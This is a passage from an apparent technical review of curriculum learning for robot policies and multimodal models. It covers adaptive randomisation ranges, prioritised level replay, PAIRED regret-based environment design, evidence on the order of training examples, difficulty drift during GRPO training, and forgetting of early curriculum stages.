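In *LocoWM* (2026), one curriculum changes the terrain on which a walking robot practises, and another sets the range of speeds it has to follow. The speed range expands by a tenth of its maximum when the robot earns more than 80% of the available tracking reward for forward or sideways movement, and shrinks by the same amount when it earns less than 50%. After an expansion, 30% of the commands come from the newly added part of the range and 70% from the part the robot has already mastered. After a failure, *HORIZON* (2026) instead moves 40% of the way from the last mastered range to the failed one. If the kitchen robot had mastered ±1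 cm and failed at ±1.5 cm, it would next try ±1.2 cm.

*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with narrow ranges because large random variations can make RL diverge, and widens them only once the policy's success rate is high enough. A robot that could learn from the full ±2 cm range from the beginning would end up training on the same heights. ADR's out-of-distribution benefit therefore comes mostly from the wider range, and widening it gradually makes it possible for the policy to learn that range.

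### Replaying and inventing environments

Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a list of environments, or levels, that the agent has already met, and returns to those from which it could learn most. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) chooses among them with the distribution

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

$P_S$ gives higher probability to levels with high estimated learning potential, such as those where the critic's reward predictions were furthest off. $P_C$ gives higher probability to levels that the agent hasn't visited recently, whose scores may be out of date. If a kitchen has a probability of 0.6 under $P_S$ and 0.1 under $P_C$, and $\rho = 0.2$, the agent replays it with probability $0.8\times0.6 + 0.2\times0.1 = 0.5$.

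PLR selects levels but doesn't design them. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced, trains an adversary to do so. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt each environment that the adversary proposes. The adversary's reward is the regret, estimated as the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's:

| Proposed kitchen | Antagonist's success | Protagonist's success | Regret |
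|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot beside the plate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Carrot behind a bottle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Carrot in a locked box | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would choose the locked box, from which the protagonist learns nothing. Rewarding regret instead leads it to choose the carrot behind the bottle, which is hard but possible to reach. Once the protagonist learns to reach around the bottle, regret falls and the adversary has to find a harder task. Dennis and colleagues report that PAIRED agents did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained with domain randomisation or with an adversary rewarded only for their failure.

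PAIRED can be slow to adapt, so *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combines it with PLR, which is used to switch quickly among the environments PAIRED has generated.

These methods come from research on agents much smaller than a VLA. ADR trained a specialised controller for one robot hand, and PLR and PAIRED trained small agents in simple simulated worlds. Work on fine-tuned multimodal models has mostly used methods that only loosely resemble these. Like PLR, RobustVLA's bandit favours disturbances that the model handles poorly or that it has rarely tried. Bao and colleagues' image editor is closer to PAIRED, but it has no antagonist to show that an image is solvable. The researchers instead filtered the images by the defender's own success rate.

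For robots, *Agentic-VLA* (2026) adjusts the rewards for sub-goals as a VLA's abilities change. It also describes EVOLVE-VLA, a 2025 method that gradually lengthens the task. Both methods adapt training to the model, but neither uses regret or widens randomisation ranges as ADR does.

### The same examples in a different order

The most careful tests of ordering use text-only models. Mordig and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles, using both SFT and RL. They compared shuffled training with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, and gave each the same number of updates. They tested OOD generalisation on problems harder than any in training. For example, they trained models on calculations with one to five steps and tested them on calculations with up to 18.

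The table shows accuracy on the hardest of these problems after GRPO. In the second task, the model must combine many quantities in one step.

| Accuracy (%) | Steps: before | Steps: shuffled | Steps: easy to hard | Quantities: before | Quantities: shuffled | Quantities: easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 27 | 28 | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 87 | 87 | 10 | 87 | 85 |
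| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Mordig and colleagues found no consistent advantage for any schedule. The order of the problems made almost no difference, although RL had a large effect in several cases. This is strong evidence against a general benefit from ordering, because the problems build on one another and so should suit a curriculum well. The researchers acknowledge that a curriculum might still speed up learning, as it did for *GanitLLM*.

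Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that ordering the training problems could worsen results. They trained a 107-million-parameter text model with GRPO on artificial reasoning problems, using the same budget for each schedule. Mixing all the difficulty levels beat training on three successive blocks, which beat training on six. They note that several recent curricula with reported gains did not hold the total budget fixed. Their comparison used one training run per schedule, so it needs repeating.

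The order of training examples can affect a model's accuracy. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.5% on GSM8K, a separate set of school problems, after shuffled training. Sorting the training problems by number of reasoning steps gave 60.4% from easy to hard (fewest steps first) and 70.9% from hard to easy. On the harder MATH test, both sorted orders beat shuffling, and easy-to-hard did best.

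Jia and colleagues say that curricula based on problem difficulty consistently beat shuffling, but in their own table all eight such orderings made Mistral-7B worse on MATH. With so many orderings and only 512 questions per test, some large differences will arise by chance. A developer could not predict from these results which order would suit a new model.

Small agents trained from scratch can be more sensitive to training order. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), an agent that practised the sections of a game level in their designed order won 94.7% of the time. Random orders averaged 89.0%, and the reverse order 48.5%. Compared with random orders, the reverse order lowered the win rate far more than the designed order raised it. Pre-trained models already have many of the basic skills that an easy stage would teach, which may be why order affects them less.

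Many reported gains also combine the effect of ordering examples with the effect of selecting them. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the two in text pre-training by shuffling the examples that a curriculum had used up to its best checkpoint. The shuffled subset beat random training on the full data, so selection helped, but the ordered version did better still. None of the VLM or VLA studies discussed here includes a comparably thorough test, so the gains of Curr-ReFT and VL-Cogito are not good evidence that their easy-to-hard order helps.

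### Difficulty that changes during training

A problem that is hard for a model can become easy during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, measured this by tracking 1,495 GSM8K problems while they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. At the start, 270 problems were of medium difficulty, meaning the model solved them 37.5% to 62.5% of the time. Only 56 of these were still in that range at the end. The overall ranking from easy to hard changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the start and end of training.

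They then compared five ways of training, with three runs of each:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 64.4 |
| Sorted once, from easy to hard | 65.2 |
| Always medium difficulty, re-estimated during training | 64.5 |
| Staged, up to moderately hard problems | 65.9 |
| Staged, continuing to harder problems | 64.1 |

In the moderately hard stage, the model trained on problems it solved in two to four of eight attempts. Moving on to problems it solved in one to three of eight lowered accuracy in all three runs. Problems the model can learn from with GRPO therefore do not necessarily improve it most, and a curriculum can become too hard.

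The best schedule beat shuffling by only 1.5 points, or about 19 test questions, and the comparison did not control for the amount of training. Sorting the problems once, using difficulty estimates that soon went out of date, gave about half the gain. The test problems also came from the same source as the training problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about out-of-distribution performance.

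Difficulty also depends on how developers measure it. When Jia and colleagues sorted the problems by the complexity of their symbols instead of by the number of steps, Llama's GSM8K score was almost the same whether training went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. For a VLM, a question might be hard because the reasoning is long, because the object is tiny or because the label is wrong. A success rate can't distinguish these cases, so an easy-to-hard curriculum based on it could end by training the model on wrong labels.

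### Forgetting the early stages

A strict curriculum stops showing the model its early material, so the model may forget it. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is why more stages gave worse results. Each new stage can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and part of the training budget goes to adjusting to the change. Their easy-to-hard schedules improved results on harder problems but worsened them across the full range.

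Ending a robot's curriculum on hard cases could defeat the curriculum's purpose, because the robot may get worse at easy ones. For example, a kitchen robot that spends its last week of practice on carrots at the far edge of the counter may become worse at picking up a carrot beside the plate.

The usual way to limit forgetting is to keep some early material in the training mixture. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that replaying even a small stock of old examples reduces forgetting when a model learns tasks in sequence. Prioritising levels that haven't been visited recently, as PLR does, has a similar effect, as does keeping 70% of a walking robot's commands within the range it has mastered. VL-Cogito keeps all its questions in every stage, although those the model always gets right produce no training signal. Curr-ReFT is more exposed to forgetting because each stage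 replaces one answer format with another. Retesting the model on the yes-or-no questions after the final stage would be a simple check.
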